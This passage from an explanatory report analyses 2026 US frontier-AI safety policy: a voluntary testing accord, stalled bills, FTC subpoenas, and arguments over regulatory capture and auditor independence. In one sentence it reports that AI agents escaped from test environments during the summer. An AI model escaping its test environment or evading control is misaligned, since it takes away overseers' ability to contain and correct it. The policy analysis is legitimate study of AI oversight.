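| Outside check | Auditors hired by each company | Yearly audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest companies |
| Legal force | None | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |

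In the economists' model of forestalling, firms would offer roughly this when a law becomes more likely. But the White House announced these deadlines, so they may reflect what the administration wanted more than any plan by the companies.

### Did the accord forestall a law?

The best evidence that the accord reduced pressure for mandatory testing comes from the people who defended it. On the day of the signing, Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen from developers. Asked why people should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he said, "Because they're outstanding people." Speaker Mike Johnson, who largely controlled what the House would vote on, did not commit to any legislation and instead spoke about the industry's statement of principles and its layers of internal and external review.

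Trump and Johnson both presented companies' self-restraint as an alternative to a law, which is what the theory of forestalling predicts. Their statements were unusually direct, and Newsom's veto message on SB 1047 contained nothing similar.

But Trump gave other reasons too. He said the models were too complex for outsiders to examine easily, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misused them. He vowed that day not to "stifle" the technology. He had dismissed limits on AI two weeks before the accord, after a summer in which the companies' self-policing had failed several times. Johnson had largely deferred to the White House, and told reporters that consensus on legislation had been "elusive".

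Congress would very probably have passed nothing before the elections even without the accord. When the accord was reached, the FRONTIER Act had been in committee for more than two months, the Senate talks had stalled, and most lawmakers were about to leave to campaign. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had already described a lack of consensus and a president opposed to regulation.

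Company testing may have made lawmakers feel less urgency, but the September debate offers little sign of that. Cruz and other Republicans said they shared the concerns about safety. They disagreed with Democrats over who should hold power and whether states should keep theirs.

The accord did give some Republicans a way to think about a future law. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina wanted to bring the industry together, find out which self-imposed rules it could work within, and perhaps turn those rules into a certification. This would be codification, and would probably produce a lighter law than Warner's. The same day, Hawley, also a Republican, wrote that pre-release testing should be mandatory.

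An industry agreement may be better at stopping a bill that is close to passing than one that is already stuck. Congress was not close to passing a mandatory testing bill in September, so that month was not a real test of whether the accord could stop one.

### Subpoenas, elections and what remained undecided

The accord did not protect its signatories from existing law. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry begun over the summer, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC reportedly wanted documents on the safety incidents and the companies' safeguards. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

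The FTC needed no new AI law for this because it can already use companies' test records as evidence of unfair or deceptive conduct, as Nonnecke pointed out in 2023. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

Trump had left the FTC off his list of agencies that could deal with AI problems. Its inquiry shows that the administration did not rely entirely on self-policing, even though it opposed new legislation. By early December, the inquiry had led to demands for information but no new safety rules or public finding against either company.

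The elections on 3 November changed the prospects for a law much more than the accord had. Democrats won the House and the Senate by wide margins. From January, Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee and Johnson will no longer control the House's agenda. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

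Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found that AI did not seem to decide many votes in the election outside some local contests. Voters may have elected the new majority because of the cost of living or Trump's unpopularity, but it could still pass an AI law. If it does, the summer's incidents will have helped put AI on the agenda, while unrelated issues will have given the law's supporters the seats they needed.

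Transformer judged strong legislation much more likely after the elections, but Trump would still have to sign it. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Democrats would probably need Republican support or a concession to offer Trump. The most obvious one is overriding state laws, which the White House has sought since 2025 and the campaigners oppose.

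As of 5 December 2026, it was still undecided whether Cruz and Klobuchar would produce a bill in the lame-duck session. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. The accord's deadline for minimum standards comes a few weeks later. By then the new Congress should know whether the six companies hired their auditors on time, but it may not know what the auditors found, because the bill that would have required publication of their reports will no longer be pending.

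## The charge that AI companies use safety to shape rules in their own favour

By September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and xAI's Elon Musk were all calling for more government oversight of AI. Some critics distrust these calls because a company that helps write a rule can shape it to suit itself. Safety testing makes this easier because it gives the company both knowledge that officials lack and a reputation for responsibility. OpenAI has faced this charge since 2023 and Anthropic since 2025.

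### A licence in Washington, a lighter law in Brussels

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside an IBM executive and the academic Gary Marcus, as Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records. He proposed an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). He also wanted independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself. These proposals would have put AI companies under the strictest level of duties. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* reports that Altman mentioned OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release.

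A month later, documents from the European Commission showed that OpenAI had been asking for lighter rules in Brussels. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes a seven-page white paper that the company sent to officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as "high risk" under the AI Act, which would have required transparency, traceability and human oversight. The company described its safeguards at length, called its approach "industry-leading", and then objected to wording that might make all its general-purpose systems high risk by default.

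The white paper came close to presenting safety work as a reason for a less strict law. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused to let legislators make them a legal minimum.

OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk, and it left out an amendment OpenAI had opposed on realistic AI-generated text and images. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI's paper may not have been decisive. A Commission source also told Perrigo that at a meeting in June 2022, OpenAI's staff did not explicitly ask for lighter rules on the basis of their safety work.

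OpenAI's requests for licences in Washington and lighter rules in Brussels can be consistent, even though they look hypocritical. ChatGPT came out during the eight months between the white paper and the hearing. The high-risk label would have applied to products OpenAI was already selling, whereas the licence was mainly for more powerful future systems. A company could sincerely hold both positions if it thought its current models were safe and future ones dangerous. It could also take both positions because it wanted few rules for its own products and a barrier to its next competitor.

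### What capture means

Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the firms they cover instead of the public. People usually trace the idea to the economist George Stigler, who argued in his 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

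Stigler listed four things that an industry may want from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. Control over entry matters most in the AI dispute. He pointed out that the American airline regulator had not let in any new major carriers since 1938. He thought an industry would often prefer control over entry to a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it.

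Firms can therefore gain from a rule that costs them money. Suppose four firms share profits of 100, so each earns 25, and a fifth firm's entry would reduce each share to 20. If a licensing rule costs each firm 3 but keeps the fifth one out, each earns 22 instead of 20. But if the fifth firm could never have afforded to enter, the rule just reduces each firm's profit from 25 to 22.

Stigler argued that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and often receive better terms than large ones. Under American oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8%.

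In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use a more exact definition of regulatory capture, in which a policy must both go against the public interest and result from industry influence on policymakers. Successful lobbying for a good law is therefore not capture. Weak or absent regulation can be capture if industry influence produced it and the public is worse off.

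Showing that a rule favours large firms does not prove regulatory capture. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) gives the economist Sam Peltzman's example of the requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective. Large companies can bear the cost much more easily than small ones, but the rule may still be good for public health on balance. To prove capture, a critic would have to show that the rule does more harm than good, or that a cheaper rule would have protected patients equally well.

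### Three accusations that need different evidence

In the AI debate, people use "capture" for at least three accusations.

| Accusation | Evidence that would support it | How safety testing could help the company |
|---|---|---|
| Companies weaken rules | Legislators drop a useful duty after companies ask them to | The company offers its testing as a reason to leave it alone |
| Companies seek strict rules that burden rivals | A company supports a duty that costs its rivals more, when a cheaper one would protect the public as well | Its tests become a standard that only rich companies can meet |
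| Officials depend on companies for knowledge | Officials cannot check the companies' methods or replace them | Its testers are the only experts available to the regulator |

The first two accusations imply opposite lobbying, so a critic can't consistently make both about the same company and rule. The third can be true even when companies are honest. The aviation regulator relied on Boeing's employees because it had too few engineers of its own, and AI regulators could end up in the same position.

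The Brussels documents support the first accusation fairly well, since OpenAI asked for changes and legislators made some of them. They do not establish capture as Wei and colleagues define it, because it is unclear whether the dropped wording would have protected anyone. Parliament also added separate duties for foundation model developers.

### Sacks against Anthropic

David Sacks, then the White House's leading adviser on AI, made the second accusation in October 2025, two weeks after California enacted SB 53. He claimed that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible" for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging startups.

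Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, whose post had prompted the attack, called it "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei published a rebuttal, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

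The accusation was weak when Sacks made it. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but it had also pushed for cuts to the stricter SB 1047. Legislators passed the chatbot laws much more because of teenagers' deaths than because of Anthropic. SB 53 also does little to keep startups out of the market, because most of its duties apply only to companies above a revenue threshold.

Sacks had a better argument by August 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a think-tank commentary on a rival proposal from OpenAI, describes a testing system modelled on aviation that Anthropic proposed on 10 June. Under the proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Such compulsory approval is much closer to the control over entry that Stigler described. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks said Amodei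 wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences, and repeated the capture charge on a podcast.

However, an approval system would restrict Anthropic too, since its models are among the first the government would want to check. Two days after Anthropic made the proposal, the Commerce Department forced the company's two newest models off the market, yet Amodei was still calling for more oversight in September. The shutdown would have given him good reason to reconsider if he had wanted only to obstruct rivals. But a company with a large testing team could get through an approval process more easily than a newcomer, so the proposal could be both sincere and good for Anthropic's business.

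Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in startups have their own interest in light regulation. Wei and colleagues warn that some corporate accusations of capture seem to serve the accusers. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reports that founders and venture capitalists in San Francisco were "ebullient" about the White House's position in October 2026, after President Trump told the industry to police itself. Capture would also include investors using their influence to keep a useful law from passing.

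### OpenAI's blueprint, provision by provision

OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June 2026, the day President Trump signed the voluntary order on frontier models. The table lists the plan's main provisions and how each might benefit the company.

| Subject | What OpenAI proposed | Possible advantage to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and reports | Companies test for severe risks and publish frameworks and reports, with some redactions | Much of this is already its practice |
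| Audits | Large developers hire an independent auditor every year | The company chooses and pays the auditor |
| Incidents | Companies report critical incidents involving deployed models | Accidents with unreleased models may not count |
| Security and whistleblowers | Companies protect unreleased models and staff who report dangers | None obvious |
| Penalties | Enforceable consequences, with no blanket immunity | The plan gives no amounts |
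| State laws | Federal law overrides state laws on the same risks | No state could add stricter rules |
| Government testing | CAISI tests the most capable models before release | CAISI could not block a release |
| Test methods | CAISI develops some of them with the companies | Companies help decide what counts as dangerous |
| Cooperation | Companies get legal certainty when they share safety information | Competitors could coordinate more easily |
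| Government purchases | Agencies avoid frontier models without a recognised evaluation | Established companies may be approved first |

The government testing is compulsory, which makes the plan stricter than Trump's order. But a developer could release a model that CAISI had advised against, as long as it published the findings and its response. It could also release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. For example, if CAISI could finish two evaluations a month and companies submitted four models, two of them could go on sale without a completed test.

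Khan objects that this rule is weakest when the regulator is busiest, and suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead. OpenAI wanted to avoid a single gatekeeper and keep companies free to release frequent updates. It also wanted the requirement to start only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, which would address part of Khan's objection.

In 2023 Altman wanted an agency that could revoke a company's licence. The 2026 plan would only let the agency test and advise, so OpenAI has moved towards lighter regulation. This shift fits the first accusation better than the second.

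OpenAI proposed preempting state laws once the federal system was in place, but Congress could pass a complete law years before anyone had built the system it required. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure some of the risks the system covers, including loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. If Congress overrode SB 53 before agreed methods existed, it would replace a working state law with a federal one that did not yet work. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane later presented the state laws as the groundwork for a national standard (Lehane, 2026).

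The provision on test methods best supports the third accusation. OpenAI wanted CAISI to work on these methods with companies, academics and security agencies, and wanted companies to supply their own measurements of self-improvement. Khan argues that whoever defines the measurement decides what counts as dangerous, so even a neutral law would in effect be an industry system if it were built on industry benchmarks. Companies have to be involved to some extent because they employ most of the experts. Khan proposes that the government publish the methods, have outsiders validate them, and keep the final decision.

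Two less prominent provisions could also limit competition. The ban on government use of unevaluated models is sensible, but Khan notes that it could limit agencies to a few established companies. The legal protection for cooperation would let companies warn one another about attacks, but it could also help them agree on when to release models, which is closer to the kind of coordination antitrust law is meant to prevent.

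The incident provision became more important over the summer, when AI agents escaped from test environments. A reporting duty limited to deployed models might not have covered an escape by an unreleased one. By September, after its own failures, OpenAI had moved towards a stricter rule and was asking Congress for a broader reporting duty.

OpenAI also disagreed with the White House about who should do the testing. It wanted CAISI, a civilian body, but the order had put the National Security Agency in charge, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

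Six House members introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks after OpenAI's plan. The bill includes the yearly audits and the preemption that OpenAI wanted, but it would also let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model, a power that OpenAI had not wanted CAISI to have.

### What interviews and spending can show

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024 to find out how companies influence American AI policy. Most of the experts worked in government, research or advocacy, and the study excluded anyone then employed by a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewers showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

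Experts named agenda-setting (influencing which problems and solutions officials consider) in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and control over information in nine. Some were concerned that safety frameworks and the White House commitments set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, because the law would then impose no new costs on them and their competitors would have to catch up.

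Most of the experts worried that industry influence would weaken regulation or prevent it. Only three interviews covered companies using regulation against competitors, the accusation Sacks later made. One economist thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. This corresponds to the case in the earlier calculation where the fifth firm could never have entered.

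Most of the experts also thought that industry had not yet captured American policy. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before any state had passed a law on frontier models. Counting how many experts mention a channel doesn't show how often it works, and showing them a list may have prompted some answers.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of industry influence in news coverage of major AI events. It identified 27 patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. One of the most common arguments it found was that regulation stifles innovation, which is mainly an argument for lighter rules. But news stories record what journalists noticed, and rarely show whether a law would have been different without the lobbying.

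Spending figures have the same weakness, because they show who was trying to influence policy but not who succeeded. According to figures cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them.

AI companies and their backers have since spent heavily on opposite sides. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million in commitments. Brockman's money was his own, not OpenAI's. The group's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The two groups wanted quite different laws, so the industry has no single position on regulation, although either side could capture policy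 if it won.

### Can a company sincerely want a costly rule?

Defenders of the companies say that people who build a dangerous technology may honestly want the government to control it. This is plausible, and one expert told Wei and colleagues that some companies could sincerely want to put public health and safety first. But many Americans distrust the companies' motives, and outsiders can't directly observe whether the companies are sincere.

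A company's willingness to accept rules that work against its interests is better evidence of its motives. Anthropic gave up little by endorsing SB 53, which mostly required what it already did. It would give up much more under its proposal to let the government block releases.

OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. It proposed the strictest rule in May 2023, when Congress was nowhere near passing one, but asked for changes to the AI Act and opposed SB 1047 when those could become law. In May 2025 Altman told senators that the country needed to "keep doing the things that have worked", testimony that Fortune (2025) described as "worlds away" from his earlier appearance. OpenAI seems to prefer strict rules when they are hypothetical. But its September 2026 request for binding rules does not fit this pattern, because it came in the same week that a bill seemed possible.

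Regulatory capture is possible even if a company is sincere. An honest company can be wrong about which rule is best, and its tests naturally look reasonable to the people who designed them. A regulator who adopted those tests without checking them could end up with a rule that suited the company but protected the public badly, even if nobody intended it.

### Do size thresholds protect small companies?

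Another reply is that testing laws exempt small companies, so the laws cannot be barriers to entry. This is a good answer to Sacks's complaint about SB 53.

But a threshold can move the barrier instead of removing it. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth that a startup reaches when it tries to join the frontier. The size of the burden depends on where legislators set the threshold and who pays. If a company has already spent $1 billion on AI, an audit costing $5 million (an invented figure) adds only half a percent. Waiting six months for permission to release a model could hurt the company far more, because it might have little other income, while an established rival could keep selling its previous model.

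So the reply is strong for rules that require companies to publish and report, and weaker for rules that require approval before release. We would also expect this from Stigler's account of politics, since small firms often win better terms from legislators than their market share would suggest.

### Who pays the auditor

Independent audits could help officials rely less on what companies tell them. But in most current proposals the company hires and pays the auditor, who may hesitate to fail a client.

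The small number of frontier developers, which Khan puts at roughly five, makes this worse. Suppose an auditor has five equally valuable clients, and any client that fails an audit will hire someone else. If the auditor honestly fails a client, it loses that client, whereas if it dishonestly passes the client, it loses nothing unless someone finds out, in which case it loses its licence and all five clients. Honesty is then more profitable only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. For an auditor with a hundred clients, the threshold is 1%.

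The FRONTIER Act's limits on financial ties between auditor and company would help, but they don't stop a company from choosing a more lenient auditor the following year. Khan suggests rotating auditors and having someone other than the company select them. If a public body assigned the auditors and paid them from a common fund, an auditor wouldn't lose income by failing a company.

Auditors might still come to think like the companies they check. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues pointed out that AI auditors already attend the same events as industry representatives. Frontier AI auditing is too new to have much of its own record. The auditors due under the White House accord could start one, but outsiders will struggle to judge their independence unless their reports become public.

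### Private regulators and government testers

Ball would go further and let private bodies regulate AI developers. The government would authorise several such bodies, and a developer could choose to join one. If that body certified that the developer met a high standard of care, the developer would be protected from civil suits over harm users caused by misusing its model. It would still have to obey other laws, such as consumer protection law.

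Ball doubts that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough, and wants private bodies to compete so that people can compare their methods. A company could not then capture the whole system by winning over one agency. But developers would be the customers, buying legal protection, and would have good reason to choose whichever body offered it on the easiest terms.

Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. But to enforce them, the government would have to recognise a lax regulator and withdraw its authorisation. That takes much of the expertise the government lacks, which is why private regulators were attractive in the first place. The same problem applies to the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, which the largest developers would have to use. An article on Stigler's legacy, *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, argues that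 the success of oversight depends more on features such as whether anyone can contest it than on whether it is public or private.

Khan thinks the government could test the models itself, since there are so few developers. It would not depend on the developers' fees, and it already has the classified information that some tests need. Hiring would be the hardest part, because the government would have to recruit people who have worked at frontier labs and can earn much more there. Khan therefore wants conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods for people who move between the labs and the government.

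Government testers would also have to be independent of politicians. If officials can stop an agency from publishing its evaluations, as they reportedly did with CAISI, outsiders can't tell whether the agency is free of company influence.
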